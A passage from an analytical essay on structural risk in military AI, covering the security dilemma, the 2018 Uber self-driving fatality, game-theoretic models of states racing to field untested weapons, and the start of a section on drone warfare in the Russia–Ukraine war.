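# Structural risks of military AI: how competition between states shapes weapons and is shaped by them

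## What structural risk means in military AI

Structural risk is danger that arises from the incentives and environment that a group of actors share, and that would largely remain if any one of them behaved differently. It does not require defective technology or malicious actors. The term comes from research on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In military affairs, the actors are mostly rival states and their armed forces, and each buys weapons partly in response to what the others have or may soon have. A state may know that a new targeting program needs another year of testing and field it anyway, because it expects an opponent to field one sooner.

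Armed forces use AI for tasks from sorting satellite images to steering drones when an enemy jams the radio link. Most of the public debate is about autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles an area after launch and dives on any radar it detects. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. For example, a program might mark forty buildings on a map as probable command posts and leave an officer to accept or reject each one. The same image-recognition software could be used in both kinds of system.

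The degree of human control over such systems also varies. With a human in the loop, a person must start each action, while with a human on the loop, the machine starts actions and a person watches and can stop them. In practice, the distinction is less clear. An officer with a long queue of strikes and fifteen seconds for each is formally in the loop, but may do little more than click to approve, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A supervisor on the loop can stop a machine only if they are paying attention and have time.

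### The last step in the chain

By 2019, writers on AI commonly sorted its dangers into accident risk, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse risk, where people use a system unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Governments then write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict the obviously dangerous products and punish culprits, but leave alone whatever made the harm likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back in the chain, at how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives change the technology.

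Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as an example of technology changing incentives. Armies mobilised by rail on interlocking timetables, which forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause and widen the war, even though many of the decisions were defensive. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

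*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives a somewhat different account of 1914. Leaders on both sides raced to move first because they believed that a fast attack could drive deep enough to disrupt the other side's mobilisation. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thought that no government would have had a reason to strike first if they had all understood their own weapons. If he is right, what governments believe about a weapon can change their incentives as much as how it performs. The same applies to military AI, because a government can rarely inspect a rival's software and has to act on a guess about how good it is.

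Zwetsloot and Dafoe used a civilian case to show how incentives change technology. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to engineers who had turned off emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. They faced a safety-performance trade-off, in which more testing or restraint reduces speed or effectiveness.

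In a 2018 investigation that drew on internal documents and seven current and former employees, Business Insider gave a similar account. But it also reported that in November 2017 a product manager circulated a document allowing only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. Their stated reason was that a sudden manoeuvre could endanger inattentive drivers nearby if the human operator did not take over in time.

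The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report after Zwetsloot and Dafoe had written, and the report complicates their example further. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier track each time, and so failed to predict her path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A feature called action suppression then delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, because Uber worried about false alarms. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency brake, but Uber's design deactivated it whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two radar sets used the same frequencies and that the brake unit could not rank competing commands. In simulations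 that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its brake would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

So both decisions about braking had technical reasons, and the evidence for commercial pressure comes largely from unnamed insiders. The two explanations are compatible, because an engineer who is really worried about false alarms can either suppress the brake or keep the car off public roads, and pressure to show progress affects which option seems possible. But much of the pressure that Business Insider described came from inside the company, through well-paid jobs and bonuses for hitting milestones. In armed forces, too, a programme manager can push a weapon into service early to advance their career, whether or not a foreign rival exists. Haste alone therefore does not establish that competition between states caused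 it.

The crash also bears on human control. The operator was on the loop, meaning that the car drove itself while she watched and was supposed to intervene if needed. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. It described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two operators to one. A naval watch officer has more training and more at stake than a lone test driver on a familiar route, but the officer would also be supervising a machine that seldom needs help.

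### Would the risk remain?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separated structural causes of risk from individual ones by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently, for example if a malicious user lost access or a careless engineer became careful. The risk should fall sharply if the cause is misuse or an accident, and stay about the same if it is structural. They suggested that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

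Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks very similarly, as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its makers intended) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented these harms.

Applying the test to a particular harm instead of a level of risk can change the result. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact. One person's behaviour would therefore probably have changed the outcome, so on DeepMind's wording the crash was not structural. Yet Uber would still have had cars on public roads with suppressed brakes and solitary operators, and the chance of some such crash would hardly have changed. The test works better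 on levels of risk than on single events. The result also depends on how large an actor one is willing to change. A different operator would have reduced the risk little, but Uber removed much of the danger from its own cars when it restored Volvo's brake and the second operator after the crash.

In an invented example, two rival states, Arland and Besk, patrol the same strait, and each protects its warships from drones with computer-controlled guns. Arland requires an officer to approve every shot, which takes eight seconds. Besk then buys attack drones that cross the guns' range in six seconds. Arland's navy responds by moving its officers from "in the loop" to "on the loop", so the guns fire by themselves and the officers can call them off. Besk's patrol aircraft now fly within range of guns that fire without approval, so Besk makes the same change. One foggy night, an Arland gun misidentifies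 a Besk rescue helicopter as a drone and shoots it down, and Besk's guns open fire in response.

An accident investigator would start with the software that misread the helicopter. Better programming would have made such errors rarer, but two sets of automatic guns would still have been at close range, and any remaining error would have been as dangerous as before. If a more cautious admiral had kept the eight-second approval, Arland's ships could not have stopped a real attack, Besk's guns would have been no slower, and Arland's government would have had strong reason to replace the admiral. If both states had agreed to keep their drones and aircraft thirty kilometres apart, officers on both sides would have had time to look before anything fired, and the risk would have dropped steeply. A danger is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense when it barely responds to one side's restraint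 but responds strongly to restraint by both.

The same shooting would be an ordinary accident if a few facts were different. Suppose Besk owns only slow, old drones, and Arland's navy skipped its winter trials because a contractor wanted payment before the end of the financial year. A stricter procurement chief would have run the trials and found the problem with fog. There were bad incentives in this case too, but they were all within Arland, which could have fixed them on its own.

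Nobody can rerun real events with a different admiral in charge, so researchers have to infer what would have happened from indirect evidence, such as what officials wrote when they made the decision and whether their policy changed when their rival's did.

### Why states have no regulator

Companies face competitive pressure too, but legislatures, agencies and courts can relieve it by setting rules and liabilities that bind every firm in a market at once. A carmaker that spends more on brakes to meet such a rule loses nothing to its rivals, who must spend it too. This oversight can be weak. When Herzberg died, the federal safety self-assessment for companies testing self-driving cars was voluntary, and Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests. Even so, a public body could examine Uber's data, publish what had gone wrong and press the federal and state governments to act.

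There is no equivalent between states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated the consequence with the view of Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary. Work thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and American forces were then at a disadvantage against opponents "operating at machine speed". This is a policy of restraint and may be sincere, but if officials on the other side hold it too, a strong enough suspicion on either side that the other is pursuing these weapons could lead both to pursue them.

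International relations scholars call this predicament the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, other states become less safe and respond in kind. The idea goes back to *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950), which argued that the dilemma arises wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group fears attack and gathers power, which leads its neighbours to prepare for the worst. The accumulation continues because no group ever feels wholly safe.

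Jervis contrasted this with life inside a state, where a householder can put bars on the windows and alarm only burglars. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended. Jervis also quoted a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built a line. If both built, the lines would cancel each other out and Britain would merely have wasted money. On balance, the memorandum recommended that Britain build. Jervis noticed that it left out the possibility that neither side would build.

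Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell an attacking force from a defending one. These two factors combine to give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defending forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even satisfied states behave like aggressors | A dilemma exists, but states' security needs may be compatible |
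| **Attacking and defending forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, and an aggressor's purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

Software probably pushes military forces towards the top row, where attack and defence are hard to tell apart. The program that lets a drone recognise a vehicle works equally well for defending a border and for crossing it. Satellites can photograph a fortress or a bomber base, but an update that changes a weapon's behaviour can't be seen from outside. Whether AI favours attack is much less clear, and the answer may differ between the sea, the air and computer networks. Even a clear answer would not settle how badly off states would be. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) built a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states did best when defence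 had a strong advantage, as Jervis would expect. As the advantage moved towards attack, their welfare fell at first and later partly recovered.

The security dilemma also has limits, since it explains only conflict between states that would each be content with things as they are. Jervis was clear that Germany in the 1930s was not such a state, and that British and French moderation did not satisfy it. When a government arms because it wants its neighbour's territory, the danger comes mainly from the government's aims, and a change in those aims would remove most of the danger.

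### Feedback loops

Herz's circle is a feedback loop, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines as a process in which a system's output becomes part of its input. Feedback loops can amplify or dampen changes. The paper's best-known example of an amplifying loop is the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs reacted to one another's trades and destabilised the market. The paper also lists military conflict as a possible result of such loops.

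*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risk into three categories. In the first, antecedent structural causes, the incentives come first. For example, a company or state releases an unsafe model before testing it thoroughly because a competitor is close behind. In the second, antecedent AI system causes, the technology comes first and changes its surroundings, as when better sensing and data analysis make a nuclear arsenal look vulnerable. These two categories match the two directions in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument. Kilian adds a third, the deleterious feedback loop, in which each direction reinforces the other. The paper's main example is the technology rivalry between the United States and China. China removed barriers between civilian research and its army, American distrust grew, and Washington restricted exports of advanced chips. The restrictions led to a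 black market in chips and sped up China's efforts to make its own.

This evidence is suggestive at best. China had industrial reasons to want its own chip factories, and Kilian does not try to measure how much of the acceleration came from the restrictions. The categories also overlap. Kilian calls the attempt to sort causes by which came first "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and accepts that all structural risks involve loops of some kind. The scheme is most useful as a reminder to look for influence in both directions. To show a loop, we need evidence that rivalry hurried a weapon into service and that the weapon, once in service, changed what the rival did.

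Even in a complete loop, two states can keep responding to each other without entering a spiral. Jervis described how, where defence has the advantage, a state can restore its security with a smaller addition of force than the one that alarmed it, and its rival's next addition will be smaller again. Suppose one side adds 100 units of force and every reply is half the size of the step before. The additions run 100, 50, 25 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 200. The states are in a spiral if every reply is instead a fifth larger than the last, because the additions then run 100, 120, 144 and keep growing until a lack of money or some other limit stops them.

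### The objection that everything is structural

Incentives play a part in nearly every accident and crime, so it is fair to ask whether "structural" describes a distinct kind of risk. Some of the concept's supporters raise this doubt by applying it so broadly. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, considers the large majority of the risk of human extinction from AI to be structural, and compares it to climate change. Kilian holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings.

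Work on industrial safety uses the word even more broadly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on three technological disasters to argue that an AI developer can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice, because of how organisations behave. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) likewise locates risk in the design of the whole system around an AI product. Both use "structure" to mean the inside of an organisation, which is reasonable but different from rivalry between states. A category that includes both will include almost anything, and such a broad category is easy to set aside. Google DeepMind's document calls structural risks "a much bigger category", notes that they often need new norms or institutions which a developer cannot supply, and concentrates its strategy on misuse and misalignment.

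The best-known reply is *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022). It treats structure primarily as a perspective one can take on any risk, and only loosely as a class of events. The Uber crash can therefore be partly an accident and partly a product of incentives. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contributed to a given danger and how much changing them would reduce it. The term can still be used for a category of risks in which such causes matter most, as long as one accepts that the category has vague boundaries.

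This answers the charge of vagueness, but a perspective that fits every case cannot by itself explain any of them. Clarke later had doubts too, and wrote in a comment on the same post that the term mostly adds needless abstraction. In Clarke's view, things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, usually in some mixture, and it is enough to keep all three in mind. That may be right for AI in general, but military rivalry is a narrower subject, and there the counterfactual test gives the term some content. Under that test, anyone who calls a danger structural must say which rival's conduct created the pressure, show that the pressure reached the people who made the decision, and explain why restraint by one side would have achieved little. A claim that fails on any of these points may still describe a serious danger, but not a structural one.

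Another worry is that the word "structural" could excuse people who deserve blame. Krueger dislikes the word "accident" because it seems to excuse developers for harms they should have foreseen. In a comment on Krueger's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the opposite is true for deployed products. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Governments could use the word that way, and a defence ministry that wants to drop a safeguard could claim that its rivals left it no choice. But a structural explanation does not excuse the governments involved. Arland's ministers could not have made the strait safe by themselves, but they could have proposed the thirty-kilometre rule to Besk, and if they never tried, they can be blamed for that.

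## A worked model of why careful states field weapons early

Suppose that Arland and Besk, the invented rivals from the strait, each have a new autonomous weapon that is almost ready. Each government can either test its weapon fully, which takes another year, or field it early. They decide at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. If one state fields early while its rival is still testing, it gains 4 units and its rival loses 4. If both field early, neither gets ahead. The units are arbitrary and stand for whatever the governments care about, such as lives, territory or money.

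Each weapon fielded without its tests has a 20 per cent chance of causing an accident, such as an unintended clash at sea, in which each state loses 15. One early weapon gives each state an expected loss of 0.2 × 15 = 3, whoever owns it, and two give each state an expected loss of 6. If only one state fields early, it gets 4 − 3 = 1 and its rival gets −4 − 3 = −7. The table lists Arland's result first.

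| | Besk tests fully | Besk fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **Arland tests fully** | 0, 0 | −7, 1 |
| **Arland fields early** | 1, −7 | −6, −6 |

Arland does better by fielding early, whatever Besk does. Fielding early gives Arland 1 instead of 0 if Besk tests, and −6 instead of −7 if Besk also fields early. Besk faces the same choice, so both states field early and get −6 each, although they would have got 0 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments knew the chance of an accident and included it in their calculations, so neither was careless.

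Each government counts only its own share of the harm. If the chance of an accident is p, fielding early changes Arland's own result by 4 − 15p, whatever Besk does, so Arland holds back only when p exceeds 4/15, or about 27 per cent. For the pair, Arland's gain of 4 cancels Besk's loss of 4, leaving only the expected harm from an accident, which is 30p. Early fielding therefore makes the pair worse off whenever p is above zero. At 5 per cent, both states still field early and each loses 1.5.

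By the test in the previous section, this danger is only partly structural. The chance of at least one accident is 36 per cent if both states field early, 20 per cent if one does and zero if neither does, so one state can cut the risk by nearly half by holding back. But if Arland alone goes back to testing, its result falls from −6 to −7 while Besk's rises from −6 to 1. A new defence minister in Arland who faced the same payoffs would have the same reason to field early.

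*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses similar tables for the contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most human mental work, and warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The conclusion that both states field weapons early holds for any numbers that keep each state's ranking of the four outcomes. The 27 per cent threshold depends on the specific numbers chosen, so it is only an illustration.

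### When moving first is worth less

If the gain from moving first alone falls to 2 but the loss from falling behind stays at 4, a state that fields early alone gets 2 − 3 = −1. This could describe two states that have little use for a lead but would feel very exposed if only the other had the weapon, which is the usual position in a security dilemma.

| | Besk tests fully | Besk fields early |
|---|---|---|
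| **Arland tests fully** | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| **Arland fields early** | −1, −7 | −6, −6 |

Arland now does best to match Besk, testing if Besk tests and fielding early if Besk fields early. If both states test, or both field early, neither gains by changing course alone, so both outcomes are stable. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but who will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave.

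Let q be the probability Arland assigns to Besk fielding early. Testing gives Arland −7q on average, and fielding early gives −1 × (1 − q) − 6q, or −1 − 5q. Fielding early is better when q is above one half. Arland will therefore field early once it thinks Besk is more likely than not to field early, even though it would rather both tested. Arland may be wrong about Besk, and Besk may field early only because it has made the same mistake about Arland.

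In this version, the best choice depends on the accident risk. Below 2/15, or about 13 per cent, fielding early is always better and the states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 27 per cent, testing is always better. In between, it is stable for both states to test or for both to field early, but mutual restraint is harder to maintain when the weapon is somewhat safer, because a state needs less suspicion of its rival to field early. At an accident risk of 25 per cent, Arland fields early only if it is more than 87.5 per cent sure that Besk will. At 15 per cent, it needs to be only more than 12.5 per cent sure.

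*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three ranges in a more complex model. Two firms continuously adjust how fast they develop a technology while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. At low risk, the only equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone) is racing. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. The model concerns profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to the United States and China.

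Researchers disagree about which game describes the race to AGI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) argues that it depends on whether the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence would be so dangerous that states are in a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt. They differ mainly over how large the risks are. Most weapons carry a much smaller shared risk than superintelligence would, so the prisoner's dilemma is probably the better starting point for them.

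But the advantage of moving first may be small. An article in Lawfare argues that competition in military AI has no end point, and that rivals copy and reverse-engineer one another's work so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up. If so, a lead soon disappears and the gain of 4 is too high. Some competitors may prefer to go second. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) showed that firms may delay a product to learn from their rivals' trials, and a defence ministry could learn from another country's accidents in the same way.

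### When reassurance works

Suppose Besk promises to test fully and Arland believes it completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, Arland's best reply is still to field early, because that gives it 1 instead of 0. For Arland to test, the payoffs would have to change, for example through an inspection scheme that lowered the payoff of any state caught fielding early by more than 1. In the stag hunt, the promise is enough, because it brings q below one half and Arland then tests.

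Even in a stag hunt, Arland has reason to doubt the promise. If Besk secretly plans to field early, it gets −1 if Arland tests and −6 if Arland does not, so it would still make the promise to persuade Arland to test. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied this problem in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, using a model where two governments decide whether to arm and neither knows how keen the other is. Each government very likely prefers that nobody arms, but there is a small chance that it would arm regardless.

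A few such governments can be enough to set off a general arms race. Suppose that 5 governments in every 100 would arm whatever happened. Another 10 arm if they see at least a 5 per cent chance that their rival will, so they arm too. That makes 15, which is enough for a further 20 governments whose threshold is 15 per cent. The total is now 35, and the remaining 65 have a threshold of 35 per cent, so all 100 arm, although 95 would have preferred that nobody did. If the group of 20 had a threshold of 16 per cent instead, the process would have stopped at 15 governments. Baliga and Sjöström worked out how the thresholds must be spread for the chain to run to the end, and showed that it can do so however rare the aggressive governments are.

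They also showed that talk can reduce the chance of an arms race almost to zero, even when nothing enforces it, if aggressive governments are rare enough. Very aggressive and very peaceful governments both send friendly messages, since both mainly want the other side to stay unarmed. A government in the middle mainly wants to match its rival, so it sends a hostile message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but leaves no doubt about what the rival will do. An exchange of friendly messages therefore shows that neither government is in the middle, and without such governments the chain cannot continue.

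This arrangement is delicate, and Baliga and Sjöström describe a mixed historical record. Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hard line. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to respect the treaties he signed. The 1963 test ban treaty may have been sincere on both sides. They add that if striking first brings a large advantage, the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, where their results about talk do not apply.

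In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. That is a problem for weapons whose most important changes are in software. But better monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled firms that suspect their rival might never stop. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait until it has seen the other stop. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

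### How much safety to give up

In practice, a government decides how much to test as well as whether to test. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that decision. The model was designed with AI developers in mind but is meant to apply to other technology races too. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

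Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), which is the safety level every team chooses.

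| What the teams know | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ | Δ/e, for the leader | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] |

Safety cannot exceed 1, and the formulas for disaster hold only while µ is too small for any team to reach that limit. Armstrong and colleagues give other formulas for larger values of µ. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if every team knows the capability of all. Halving the enmity reduces the last two figures to 19 and 23 per cent. With five teams at full enmity, the three figures are 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

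Knowledge of capabilities generally raises the risk in this model because it shows teams when cutting safety is a worthwhile gamble. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. When µ and enmity are both low, however, the risk can be lower if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Extra teams usually raise the risk, though not always when each team knows only its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise found that splitting an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

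Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption and applied the model to two states developing a military technology. Each state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety, but state 1 now wins with probability

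exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

where m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 5 and 98 per cent when m is 20. State 1's expected payoff is s₁ times its chance of winning, plus (1 − η) × s₂ times its rival's chance, where η is enmity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises a state's chance of winning. They also qualified the earlier finding about information, showing that knowing a rival's capability makes a race riskier only when the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, this happens above m = 6. Below that, the race is safer if both states know each other's capability, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble. Risk also rises if the eventual loser runs dangerous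 tests of its own.

The model's historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This fits the idea that a state will rush if it thinks it is behind. But the United States learned in 1961 that it was not behind, and it still had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Fear of being behind cannot explain that continued buildup. The figures also don't measure how much safety each side gave up.

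The same difficulty arises with the atomic bomb, the standard example of a state accepting terrible risks because it feared a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. By then, something other than the race with Germany must have kept the project going.

### Waiting for a safer version

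*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the problem. Two states begin with limited knowledge of a technology and have a fixed chance of learning more in each period. There are three levels of knowledge, and the technology is completely safe at the third. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version carries the greatest risk of a disaster, which lowers each state's payoff by 1. The winner of the race gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is again enmity. Because e is always less than 1, a disaster is worse than losing.

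In the model, safety improvements can backfire. In an example with fairly low enmity (e = 0.3), one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20 per cent the leader can wait too. Suppose engineers cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent. With the other values in the example, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from under 5 per cent to over 16 per cent, because both states now deploy a weapon they had been holding back. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. Once the risk is low enough that both states always deploy the weapon, further improvements reduce the danger.

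Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. If enmity is high and the trailing state has a weapon good enough to give it a real chance, it will gamble on that weapon. If the state catches up, it can get the same military effect from a version it understands better. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, a close race is more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams make one choice and cannot wait, while Stafford's states can hold out for more knowledge. So the gap between two rivals does not by itself show how much safety they will give up. Enmity is a better guide, since in all three models more of it never makes the race safer.

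### Whether competition also rewards safety

In all of these models, safety puts a state at some disadvantage in the race. An experienced officer might reply that an untested weapon is usually a bad weapon. Drones that miss their targets or attack their own side lose battles, so a force that wants to win has reason to test them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a related point about AI in defence. The United States developed strict risk thresholds while trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, and the paper argues that dropping them in the name of a race with China weakens security as well as safety.

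The prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section can include this objection. Suppose an early weapon has a chance f of not working, in which case it gives no advantage. Fielding early is then worth 4 × (1 − f) − 3 more than testing, whatever the rival does. If the weapon fails more than a quarter of the time, both states will test it without any treaty. Self-interest may also explain why states have held back from using biological weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the argument that states have seldom used them, even though the treaty against them is weak, because the weapons are likely to infect the user.

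Some apparent evidence for the objection has another explanation. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting on a next-generation fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because they think losing such a race is only slightly worse than winning it. This explanation doesn't depend on whether reliability wins battles.

The objection is weakest where reliability and safety differ. A naval gun that fires the instant it detects a possible drone may be very effective in battle but very dangerous in a crowded strait in peacetime. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, so that a breakdown in communications could not stop them from responding. According to Stafford and colleagues, he knew that this raised the risk of someone lower down starting a nuclear war by mistake. Stafford and colleagues accept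 that designing a weapon for maximum advantage may reduce some shared risks, but they expect a trade-off between advantage and safety to remain for others.

States may also accept great risk to themselves. Stafford and colleagues tried a version of their model in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and their two main results still held. They cite the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. A government at war will tolerate that many deaths, but it is unclear from the total how many people would have died if the same force had trained more slowly.

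*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants, playing in pairs, repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate gain but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. People often chose the unsafe move even when the maximum was 90 per cent. The two tests planned in advance found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and no significant link between a person's general attitude to risk and their choices. People were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it, but these findings are more tentative because the analyses were not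 planned in advance. Defence ministries also have more time and more advisers than someone playing a game. Still, the results count against the idea that a risk to oneself is enough to produce caution.

How quickly a military discovers faults probably matters most. A drone unit at the front finds out within days if its weapons do not work, and has every reason to demand better ones. A system meant for a rare crisis may wait years for its first real use. If it makes a disastrous mistake once in a hundred engagements, a navy that runs fifty realistic trials has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none. Its officers could then field the system honestly believing it was reliable and safe.

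## Jamming and autonomous drones in the Russia–Ukraine war

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, small drones have become the main weapon of the war. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports an estimate by Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, that they accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes by September 2026. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft that hobbyists originally built for racing. A pilot steers it using live video from its camera and flies its explosive into the target. Each side has tried to cut the link between the other's pilots and their drones, and each has found several ways to keep its own drones working. Some keep the pilot in control, while others pass part of the pilot's work to software.

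| Type of drone | First reported use | Link to a person in flight | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted FPV drone | 2022 | Radio | Pilot |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Mid-2023 | Radio, until the pilot locks on | Pilot |
| Fibre-optic drone | August 2024, at scale | Cable | Pilot |
| Russian V2U | February 2025 | Mobile network at first, later none | Reportedly software |
| Russian Molniya with AI targeting | May 2026 | None | An operator picks the site, software reportedly picks the object |

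### Cutting the radio link

The first FPV drone attacks, in 2022, were an unpleasant surprise for Russian troops, according to Ukrainska Pravda. Russia soon built FPV drones in large numbers. Lawfare reported in 2024 that Vladimir Putin was promising to raise drone production nearly tenfold, to about 1.4 million that year. In the battle for Chasiv Yar, drones had hit as many as 90 per cent of the wounded Ukrainian soldiers who reached a first-aid post.

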